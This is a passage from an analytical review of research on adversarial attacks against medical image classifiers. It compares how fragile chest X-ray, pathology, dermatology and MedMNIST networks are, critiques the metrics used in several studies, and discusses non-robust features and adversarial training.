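Konz and Mazurowski also tested one medical dataset from outside radiology, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which the network had to recognize moles. Its label sharpness was about 1 × 10⁻⁴, which is lower than in any of the radiology datasets and near the top of the range for natural-image datasets. The networks' fragility was between that of the radiology and natural-image networks for some architectures and close to that of the natural-image networks for others.

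This fits the idea that similar classes make networks fragile, but it counts against a general claim about medical images. It is also some evidence against the standardization hypothesis, because clinics photograph skin lesions with standard methods and framing. However, part of these images' lower label sharpness may come from their having three colour channels.

A more direct test would keep the images and change only the labels. Konz and Mazurowski came close to this with their brain CT scans. They trained networks either to detect any kind of bleeding or to detect only epidural bleeding, which occurs between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. Label sharpness was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the first task and 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ for the second. All six architectures were more accurate on the second task, at 80% to 85% compared with 73% to 76%. (The text says that all six also had a lower loss, but the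 table beside it shows a higher loss for VGG-16 and VGG-19.)

They did not report attacks on these networks. If minimal perturbations are proportional to 1/K, they should be about 30% smaller for networks that detect any bleeding than for those that detect epidural bleeding. The scanner, anatomy and image size would be the same for both tasks, but a comparison would still need to account for the difference in clean accuracy.

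## How much does fragility vary among medical classifiers?

Medical classifiers may not share a typical level of fragility, since three studies found differences between tasks. Konz and Mazurowski's skin-lesion networks were less fragile than most of their radiology networks. Joel and colleagues' three cancer-imaging networks did not all fail at the same perturbation size, and Rodriguez and colleagues' dermoscopy networks failed at much smaller perturbations than their OCT networks.

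*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct case against generalizing. Robust accuracy varied widely with the training data, the test images and the architecture, and the paper calls earlier reports of 100% attack success on chest X-rays "far from true". The warning is reasonable, since all 16 earlier studies it reviewed had used a single chest X-ray dataset. But the paper's results are hard to interpret because it doesn't report how the networks scored on the same measure before the attack.

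### Chest X-ray networks with 18 outputs

Ghamizi and colleagues tested six DenseNet-121 networks, each trained on a different collection of chest X-rays. Five were trained on NIH (also called ChestX-ray14), CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC and RSNA respectively, and the sixth on the first three combined. A ResNet-50 trained on the combined collection was also tested. Each network gives 18 scores, one per disease, and a patient may have several of the diseases or none. The main attack was PGD with 25 steps at 1/255.

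To score these networks, they defined k-accuracy, which compares the k diseases that the network ranks highest with the top k in the correct labels:

$$\text{acc}_k(x, y) = \frac{\big|\,T_k(y) \cap T_k(M(x))\,\big|}{k}$$

Here y is the list of correct labels, with 1 for a disease that is present and 0 for one that is absent. M(x) is the network's list of scores for image x, and T_k gives the k diseases with the largest values. If two of the network's top three diseases are also among the top three in the labels, the image scores 2/3. The k-robust accuracy is the average score over attacked images.

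On NIH images with k = 1, the NIH-trained network scored 13.8% under attack and the CheXpert-trained network 1.6%. The test images also made a large difference, with the NIH network scoring 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images. With k = 3, the PadChest network reached 53.6% on PadChest images, the highest figure in the study. Architecture had a smaller and less consistent effect. Of the two networks trained on the combined collection, the DenseNet did better on NIH images (4.8% against 3.3%) and the ResNet did better on PadChest images (11.4% against 8.6%).

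Ghamizi and colleagues also misreport Ma and colleagues as finding that vulnerability fell as the number of labels increased, when the study found that it rose. That finding fits Ghamizi and colleagues' point elsewhere that tests with only two classes overstate robustness, but it fits less well with their claim that 18-label networks resist attacks that defeated two-class ones.

### What k-accuracy measures

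The definition of k-accuracy doesn't specify how to handle ties. More than half of the NIH X-rays show no disease, so all their labels are 0, and the "top" disease is whichever one the sorting program puts first. An X-ray with one disease has the same problem at k = 3, because two of its top three labels are arbitrary. The NIH collection also has labels for only 14 diseases, so at least four of the 18 outputs have no label to be checked against.

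The measure also doesn't account for whether a score is high or low. Suppose the program breaks ties by putting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, first. A network correctly gives every disease a low score on a healthy X-ray, but pneumonia scores slightly higher than the others, so the network's k-accuracy at k = 1 is zero. If an attack then raises the score for atelectasis to 95%, the network reports a disease that the patient doesn't have, and its k-accuracy on this image rises to 100%.

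A network that ranked the 18 diseases at random would have an average k-accuracy of 5.6% (1/18) at k = 1 and 16.7% (3/18) at k = 3. Several of the robust accuracies at k = 1 are near or below that level. Without the k-accuracy on clean images, we can't tell how much of the low accuracy the attack caused. Ghamizi and colleagues report only that every network had an average AUC above 0.79 on clean images, which can't be converted into k-accuracy.

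Their results for transferred attacks, computed on one network and used against another, give a clue to the missing figures. The table shows the scores on NIH images. Each range covers attacks computed on the five other DenseNets.

| Network under attack | White-box, k = 1 | Transferred, k = 1 | White-box, k = 3 | Transferred, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 15.7–15.8% | 21.4% | 21.6–21.8% |
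| CheXpert | 1.6% | 1.3–1.4% | 6.3% | 6.1–6.4% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 9.0–10.0% | 34.9% | 34.9–35.4% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 8.0–8.5% | 27.9% | 27.0–27.5% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 7.1–7.3% | 21.2% | 26.1–27.6% |
| Combined | 4.8% | 2.3–2.5% | 32.1% | 36.1–36.8% |

At k = 1, the white-box attack did less damage than a transferred attack to three of the six networks, although a white-box attack should do more. The network the transferred attack came from also made almost no difference. The transferred attacks may all have been about as damaging as the white-box ones, or they may have done very little, in which case the transferred scores are close to the missing clean scores.

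The second possibility would also explain the odd rise in k-accuracy at k = 1, from 3.8% to 8.1%, as Ghamizi and colleagues raised the budget from 0.5/255. They suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space of perturbations. But k-accuracy at k = 3 fell from 34.6% at 0.5/255 to 13% at 4/255, so the attack does seem to have become stronger.

The paper doesn't name the network in this test, but the figures fit the DenseNet trained on the combined collection. If that network's clean scores were close to its transferred ones, it started at about 2.4% for k = 1 and 36% for k = 3. As the white-box attack got stronger, its k = 1 score then rose to 3.8%, 4.8% and finally 8.1%, while its k = 3 score fell to 34.6%, 32.1% and finally 13%. The k = 1 score would then start below random guessing and improve under stronger attacks, which makes it useless for judging robustness. The gap between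 the NIH network (13.8%) and the CheXpert network (1.6%) would also have existed before the attack.

Ghamizi and colleagues also tried a targeted version of PGD, which pushed each network towards diseases that rarely occur alongside its original top answer. This reduced the NIH network's score from 13.8% to 2.7% at k = 1 and the RSNA network's score to zero at both k = 1 and k = 3. They don't restate the budget, and the scores have the same problems with ties, but the result gives little support to the idea that these networks resist attack.

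Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, avoided the problem with ties by measuring AUC. They trained four networks on CheXpert to predict six labels: five diseases and "no finding". White-box PGD reduced the average AUC from 0.83–0.88 to 0.03–0.09, so the networks nearly always scored images without a label above images with it. Transferred PGD did less damage, reducing the average AUC to 0.15–0.57 depending on the pair of networks. Having several labels therefore did not protect these networks.

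Rao and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.3 without stating its scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this would allow changes of more than 76 brightness levels, so the result doesn't show how small a perturbation can fool a classifier. They also found that very large budgets and extra steps made some attacks weaker, which suggests a poor search rather than robust networks.

### Early studies with smaller drops

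*Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) reports one of the tests that Ghamizi and colleagues dispute. The researchers trained two large networks to separate X-rays with any disease from those with none, then attacked 200 test images. Accuracy on unaltered images was 70% to 73%. Five white-box gradient attacks reduced it to 0% or 1%. When the same attacks were computed on one network and used against the other, accuracy was 43% to 59%.

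These attacks enlarged the perturbation until the network gave a wrong answer. With no fixed limit on perturbation size, such attacks should succeed on nearly every image against almost any classifier, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues don't report how large the perturbations were. Stopping at the smallest successful change also makes transferred attacks less likely to succeed, because a perturbation that only just crosses one network's decision boundary may well not cross another's.

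Their results also show that the benefit of average pooling is limited, though Dong and colleagues say it makes medical networks much more robust. Under white-box gradient attacks, accuracy was zero or nearly zero with either kind of pooling. Average pooling raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points only when the attack was generated on the other network.

In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) report much smaller drops. They fine-tuned three ImageNet networks to sort skin lesions into ten classes, using half of a 1,300-image collection. Averaged over three attacks, accuracy fell by 7 points for Inception v3, 18 for Inception v4 and 25 for MobileNet.

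The averages hide a large difference between the attacks, as the accuracies for each one show:

| Network | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool and saliency attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 81.0% | 43.0% | 73.4% |
| MobileNet | 80.0% | 27.4% | 71.0% |

Paschali and colleagues describe all three attacks (FGSM, DeepFool and the saliency attack) as black-box, with perturbations computed on independently trained networks. DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary and the saliency attack changes only selected pixels, so their perturbations are closely tailored to one network and often transfer badly to others. FGSM did far more damage even though it takes only one step. The small average drops therefore mostly reflect poor transfer, and they don't show that skin-lesion networks can withstand a strong white-box attack.

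The ranking of the networks still conflicts with the theory that oversized networks cause fragility. MobileNet, the smallest of the three, lost the most accuracy, but the theory predicts that it should have lost the least. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) also found large differences between architectures for skin lesions. All five networks it tested were highly vulnerable after standard training. Adversarial training worked well for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, but much less well for two compact designs, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2.

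### Retinas, lungs and tissue slides

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that the ranking of image types by fragility can change with the parameters a network starts from. The ranking should stay roughly the same across experiments if medical images, or each type of medical image, had a characteristic level of fragility. They trained networks on fundus photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph-node tissue, starting from either ImageNet parameters or random ones. They then attacked each network with perturbations of up to about two and a half brightness levels, computed on a separately trained copy. The table gives the AUC, averaged over two attacks (FGSM and PGD) and two architectures.

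| Starting parameters | Attack | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | Transferred | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Random | None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Transferred | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

With ImageNet parameters, the tissue networks were the hardest to fool and the fundus networks the easiest. With random parameters, the tissue networks had the lowest AUC under attack, although the three types were close together. The attacks were made on one copy of a network and transferred to another, so the results depend partly on how similar the copies were, and a white-box attack might produce a different order. But the results show that a ranking of fundus, X-ray and tissue networks may apply only to networks trained in a particular way.

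At the same budget, Bortsova and colleagues could already see a subtle change in the X-rays but could hardly see one in the fundus or tissue images. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice could therefore use a larger budget on some types of image than on others.

Fragility can also differ greatly between two tasks that use the same type of image. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained networks to identify subtypes of kidney cancer and stomach cancer from tissue slides. They split each slide into small tiles, attacked the tiles with white-box PGD and averaged the network's answers for each patient. These are the AUCs:

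| Budget | Kidney, ResNet-50 | Stomach, ResNet-50 | Kidney, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.782 | 0.958 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.380 | 0.944 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.029 | 0.908 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.000 | 0.827 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.00075, the kidney ResNet still ranked most cases correctly, while the stomach ResNet ranked nearly all of them in the wrong order. The architecture, attack and staining method were the same. But the stomach network was much less accurate before the attack, and it was trained on 191 patients rather than 897. The difference may come from how well each network had learned its task rather than from the appearance of the tissue.

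Replacing the kidney ResNet with a vision transformer made about as much difference as changing the task. The transformer's advantage is also found outside medicine. Benz and colleagues' ViT-B/16 withstood small perturbations better than their ResNet-50 on everyday photographs. But PGD still fooled the kidney transformer on 61% of tiles at a budget of 0.1. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes attacks that exploit how transformers relate distant parts of an image. These attacks matter because most large pathology models are now transformers.

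Medical classifiers still differ in fragility after adversarial training. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied AutoAttack, with a perturbation size of 4/255, to networks for five kinds of medical image. Networks that relied on easily disrupted patterns scored 0% on all five, so they looked equally fragile at that perturbation size. Adversarially trained networks kept 92% of their clean balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) on abdominal CT slices, but only 76% on tissue slides.

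### Is any medical network as robust as an ImageNet one?

Medical classifiers vary in fragility, so some may be no more fragile than ordinary ImageNet networks. Rodriguez and colleagues' five-layer chest X-ray network is one candidate, if their budgets are in brightness levels and their attack worked properly. Another is the kidney ResNet that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested. At a budget of 0.0015, PGD fooled it on 50% of individual tiles and AutoAttack on 49%.

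If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that budget would be 0.38 of a brightness level. A perturbation of only 0.3 of a level fooled Benz and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50 on about 85% of the images it had classified correctly, so the kidney network would be clearly more robust. But Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, and developers often divide pixel values by ImageNet's standard deviation, about 0.22. On that scale, the budget would be less than a tenth of a level, at which PGD fooled the ImageNet network on no more than about 31% of images, so the kidney network would be more fragile. The two tasks also have different numbers of classes, but the pixel scale alone is enough to reverse the result.

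Neither candidate comes from a study that attacked both medical networks and networks for everyday photographs under the same conditions. Joel and colleagues included both kinds, as did Konz and Mazurowski, and both studies found the medical networks more fragile overall. A matched study that found medical networks equally robust would be much stronger evidence against the general claim than wide variation among medical networks, because fragility could vary greatly between medical tasks and still be higher on average than for everyday photographs.

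### Networks that never learned a diagnosis

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison than earlier studies had, but they may not have tested working medical classifiers. They ran seven attacks on seven architectures, using tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays, with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They state that they used networks with ImageNet parameters "without fine-tuning". Such a network sorts images into 1,000 everyday categories, none of which is a diagnosis, and they don't explain how they turned its outputs into medical answers. If they replaced the final layer with an untrained one, the network would have been close to guessing.

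The paper's attack success rate is the share of images that the network gets wrong after the attack, including any that it got wrong before. With nine equally common tissue types, a network that guessed at random would therefore have an attack success rate of 89% even without an attack. The paper's text does not give the accuracies on clean images that would show how much the attacks added.

The results suggest that the attacks added little in many cases. For convolutional networks, the success rate of transferred attacks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% while the perturbation budget grew 16-fold. Averaged over all the networks, six of the seven attacks succeeded between 80.5% and 81.4% of the time when transferred, even though one of the six was single-step FGSM. By contrast, when Bortsova and colleagues raised the budget of a transferred PGD attack sixfold on trained fundus networks, AUC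 fell from 0.72 to 0.34.

Curl and colleagues conclude that the size of a perturbation has little effect on whether an attack succeeds. A simpler explanation is that the networks misclassified most of the images before any attack. White-box success rates also barely changed with perturbation size, but this could be because 2/255 was already enough to fool almost every network. We can't tell from these results how easily an attacker could fool a network that had learned to diagnose disease.

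## Does the fragility come from the images or from the training?

Standard training optimizes a network only for accuracy on unaltered images, so it does not steer the network toward patterns that survive an attack. This could explain why medical classifiers are fragile without any cause specific to medicine. If so, training the same network differently should make it much harder to fool on the same images.

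Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed this idea into a theory that they could test. They call any numerical property of an image a feature, and a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a tiny perturbation can turn it against the label. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f that averages zero, this means

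$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

where 𝔼 is the average over images and the minimum covers every perturbation δ within the budget.

Suppose a disease leaves a faint pattern across a greyscale scan of 224 by 224 pixels, making half the pixels 0.5 levels brighter and the other half 0.5 levels darker. Healthy scans have the reverse pattern, and random noise of about 5 levels per pixel hides both from the eye. A network can still tell the scans apart by adding up the pixels that the disease brightens and subtracting the ones it darkens. Over all 50,176 pixels, the total averages +25,088 for diseased scans and −25,088 for healthy ones, while noise typically shifts it by only about 1,120. The sign of the total is therefore almost never wrong on clean images, but an attacker can reverse it by moving every pixel one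 level against the pattern.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks learn such features. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, picked a random target class such as "cat", and perturbed the photograph until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then changed its label to "cat". After they had done this to the whole training set, most labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

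If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful and scored about 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. On Restricted ImageNet, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

One objection is that the perturbations might also carry faint traces of features that people can see. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. They also ran a stricter version of the experiment in which the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that relied on the visible content would then have learned the wrong label for each class and done badly on the clean test. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted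 ImageNet.

These experiments don't show that every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that exploit no useful feature, and a network trained on them learned nothing that helped with real images.

### The same test on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-target test in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, using five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardized medical images. The images were 32×32 pixels. The networks started from random parameters because ImageNet parameters would have brought in features from photographs. The researchers made the mislabelled training sets using PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255.

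The new networks classified clean images far better than chance. Their balanced accuracy was 59.2% on PathMNIST, which has nine types of tissue from bowel-cancer slides, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, it was 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Medical images therefore also contain useful non-robust features, and standard networks learn them.

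The PathMNIST result is close to the 63.3% on CIFAR-10, which has a similar number of classes, although the networks and attack settings differed. Mouton and colleagues did not run the stricter version with fixed targets, so visible traces may account for a little of the accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain a gain of 48 percentage points over guessing.

### What changes when the training changes

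Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, using a method called TRADES that balances accuracy on clean images against giving the same answer under attack. They then ran AutoAttack on all the networks at 4/255. The accuracy of the standard networks fell to 0.04% or less. The adversarially trained networks did much better:

| Task | Same answer for every image | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, attacked |
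|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 11% | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 50% | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 25% | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| OrganSMNIST (abdominal CT) | 9% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 50% | 74.8% | 64.8% |

A network that gave the same answer for every image would keep the score in the first column under any attack. For ultrasound that score is 50%, so the trained network's 64.8% is only 14.8 points better. The results for tissue slides and CT are stronger, because a constant answer would score only about 10%.

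This robustness reduced accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on PathMNIST and from 82.9% to 72.6% on OctMNIST. The non-robust features had evidently helped the models classify clean images, so a hospital that never expects an attack might reasonably want to keep them.

They helped much less when image quality changed. Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images altered by blur, noise, contrast changes and compression. On PathMNIST, the standard network averaged 24.9% and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. On OctMNIST, the figures were 27.7% and 60.9%. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, also found that standard networks do badly on PathMNIST when image quality drops. Their ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on clean images but only about 40% under motion blur.

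The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where adversarial training did not give the best results on altered images and even the network trained only on non-robust features did well on them. A pattern that an attacker can easily reverse may still survive ordinary blur and noise.

### Do the images still matter?

Adversarial training largely worked on these datasets, against perturbations several times larger than those that defeated Ma and colleagues' networks. It would have failed if the classes were too similar to separate robustly. This result agrees with the earlier finding that differently labelled medical images are usually far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. The images and architecture stayed the same, so the training must account for most of the rise in accuracy from near zero to 57–74%.

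The images matter too. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the images while keeping standard training. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images so that the only useful features left were ones that an adversarially trained network relied on. A network trained on these images in the standard way was fairly robust on the original test set. They conclude that vulnerability is "also a property of the dataset". Fragility arises when images contain useful non-robust features and training lets the network use them, so it can be reduced by removing those features or by training the network not to use them.

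Medical images could therefore still be a special case. They might contain more non-robust features than photographs do, or their visible signs of disease might be harder to learn, which would make standard training rely more on the hidden ones. The success of adversarial training doesn't rule out either possibility, because it shows that a robust solution exists but gives little evidence of how far standard training departs from it on medical images compared with photographs.

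*SORA* (2026) provides some evidence that the images affect how well a training method works. It concerns fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a one-step attack. This can go wrong when the network learns to resist the one-step attack but stays defenceless against stronger ones. The paper tests several fast methods with the same architecture on PathMNIST and on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was:

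| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 1.9% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 35.5% | 18.6% |

N-FGSM and AAER gave some protection on photographs but almost none on tissue slides. The paper attributes this to the slides' finer textures, more similar classes and uneven class sizes. The datasets differ in all three ways at once, so comparing them can't separate the effects. But with SORA, which adjusts the size of the attack step during training, accuracy was nearly twice as high on the tissue slides (PathMNIST) as on ImageNet-100, probably partly because PathMNIST has only nine classes.

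### Everyday photographs under the same attack

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) provides the best comparison for Mouton and colleagues' networks, as it also uses AutoAttack at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, whose images are also 32×32 pixels, two standard networks kept 0.03% and 0.04% accuracy, while adversarially trained ones kept 48% to 66%, depending on the method and architecture. The medical networks did slightly better, at 57% to 74%, but they were trained for 4/255, while the CIFAR-10 networks were trained for 8/255. Four of the five medical tasks also had fewer classes than CIFAR-10.

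*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) summarizes the strongest defended networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, whose newest entries date from 2024. The best CIFAR-10 network is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.3% accurate under attack at 8/255, twice the medical budget. The best ImageNet network, which sorts images into 1,000 classes, is 78.8% accurate on clean images and 62.1% accurate under attack at 4/255. So the best photograph networks do better than the medical ones, but they follow years of competition and often used far more data. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 entries used extra training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes work in which large sets of synthetic images made CIFAR-10 networks more robust, with an apparent ceiling near 90%.

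The loss of clean accuracy from defending a network isn't unusual in medicine either. Bunzel compared defended networks with standard ones of the same or similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both within the medical range of 2 to 12.

None of this shows whether standard medical networks are more fragile than standard photograph networks, because both have almost no accuracy left at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and Mouton and colleagues don't report results for smaller budgets.

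*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* includes results at 1/255 for photographs, and they vary widely. The standard CIFAR-10 networks kept 38% to 39% accuracy, but a standard ResNet-50 trained to recognize 200 bird species fell from 73.7% to 0.15%, and a DenseNet-121 fell from 76.9% to 0.05%.

The bird ResNet-50 is an unusually good control for Ma and colleagues' medical networks. It had the same architecture, started from ImageNet parameters and took images of the same size. It was also trained on fewer than 6,000 images, whereas most controls have had far more training images than the medical networks. Ma and colleagues' networks kept between 0% and 0.43% accuracy under PGD at this budget, so the bird network was about as fragile. The comparison isn't exact, because the bird network was tested with AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, and an attacker had 199 wrong species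 to choose from, many of them similar to the right one. Even so, a network can be this fragile without being trained on any medical images. There are no results for the bird network at 0.3/255, where the chest X-ray network was more fragile than ordinary ImageNet networks.

The bird classifiers were also harder to defend than the medical ones. After adversarial training by various methods, they kept only 10% to 27% accuracy against perturbations of 4/255. Standard adversarial training cut the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from 73.7% to 34.6%, a far larger drop than on any of the five medical tasks.

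### Medical images at larger sizes

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from small, two-dimensional images and one kind of convolutional network. Shrinking a scan to 32 pixels could erase small lesions that a doctor would need to see, as well as fine patterns that an attacker would exploit. Standard networks for larger images tend to be easier to fool, so a method that resists attacks at 32 pixels may not do so at clinical resolution.

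In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks on larger images. They used 191,027 chest X-rays and about 3,000 knee MRI slices, both at 256 pixels per side, and 64-pixel patches from lung CT scans. The adversarial training used perturbations of up to 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness levels. On the chest X-rays, small perturbations sharply reduced the standard network's performance but only slightly reduced that of the adversarially trained one. Robust training can therefore work on more realistically sized medical images, though only for smaller perturbations than Mouton and colleagues used.

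Adversarial training significantly reduced the AUC on clean images for MRI and CT, where data were limited, and reduced it less on the large X-ray collection. Han and colleagues recovered most of the lost AUC with dual batch normalization, and found no significant difference from standard training. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network according to their average and spread. Attacked images shift those statistics, so the dual version keeps separate normalization parameters for clean and attacked images.

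This technique still has a drawback. The two sets of parameters act almost like two networks with shared filters, and a hospital wouldn't know which set to use for an image that might have been attacked. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried the same technique on kidney-cancer slides and found that it protected the network well, but no better than ordinary adversarial training.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found ordinary adversarial training very effective. Under PGD at their three budgets, the adversarially trained kidney ResNet had AUCs of 0.951, 0.944 and 0.932, while the standard network's AUC fell as low as 0.429. Adversarial training lowered the AUC on clean images only from 0.960 to 0.954. The budgets were very small, but medical and ImageNet networks seem to differ at small budgets, so it matters that changing the training removed most of the weakness there.

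Han and colleagues also asked six radiologists to rate how well saliency maps pointed to the disease, on a scale from 0 to 5. For X-rays, the average was 0.57 for the standard network, 2.20 for the adversarially trained one and 2.69 with dual normalization. Networks trained with random noise instead of attacks scored 1.14 to 1.35. These ratings fit the idea that standard networks rely on patterns that doctors don't recognize, although a clearer map doesn't directly measure robustness.

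On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, their network with dual normalization came close to the standard one overall but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. These results were less encouraging than Mouton and colleagues' results on artificially altered images. Adversarial training may help with blur and noise but not with the many other ways in which hospitals differ.

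Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, found that the benefit of adversarial training depends on the task. It made networks more robust on chest X-rays 225 pixels wide without lowering clean accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy on lung ultrasound. On mammograms 1,024 pixels wide, it improved accuracy under attack by 5 points or less at most attack budgets, partly because the standard network was already fairly hard to fool.

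They suggest that high resolution makes attacks harder, which is the opposite of what most experiments on image size have found. The way they measured the perturbation budget may explain the conflict. Their description suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean size. If so, the same budget lets each pixel in an image 1,024 pixels wide change only about a fifth as much as in one 225 pixels wide. They also trained the mammogram networks with a budget of 0.15 but tested them at values up to 8 and beyond, so the small benefit may partly reflect weak training.

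### Small networks trained from scratch

If standard training is enough to produce fragility, small networks never trained on ImageNet should also be fragile. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four network designs, each with fewer than a million parameters, on seven MedMNIST tasks. They started from random parameters and used only 50 training images per class, with no adversarial training.

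All four designs were fragile. Under PGD, the most resistant one kept 30% of its clean score, averaged over budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. ZACH-ViT, a compact transformer that ignores the position of each image patch, kept 18%. On PneumoniaMNIST, its score fell from 0.81 to 0.23. A medical network can therefore be fragile without ImageNet pretraining or tens of millions of weights.

The experiment is less decisive about overparameterization. The pneumonia networks were trained on only 100 images, so even a network with 100,000 parameters would have 1,000 per image, and Ma and colleagues could still call it oversized. Many of the networks had also learned their tasks poorly. ZACH-ViT, for example, scored only 0.46 out of 1 on unperturbed PathMNIST images.

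Averaging over budgets also hides the budgets at which the networks failed. A network that kept 72% of its clean score at 1/255 and nothing at the three larger budgets would average 18%, and so would one that kept 18% at all four. The first would be far more robust to the smallest attacks. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero could have shown which case was closer to the truth by reporting each budget separately. The same experiment could test whether standard training produces more fragile networks on medical images than on photographs if it also included PGD results below 1/255 and CIFAR-10 networks trained on equally few images.
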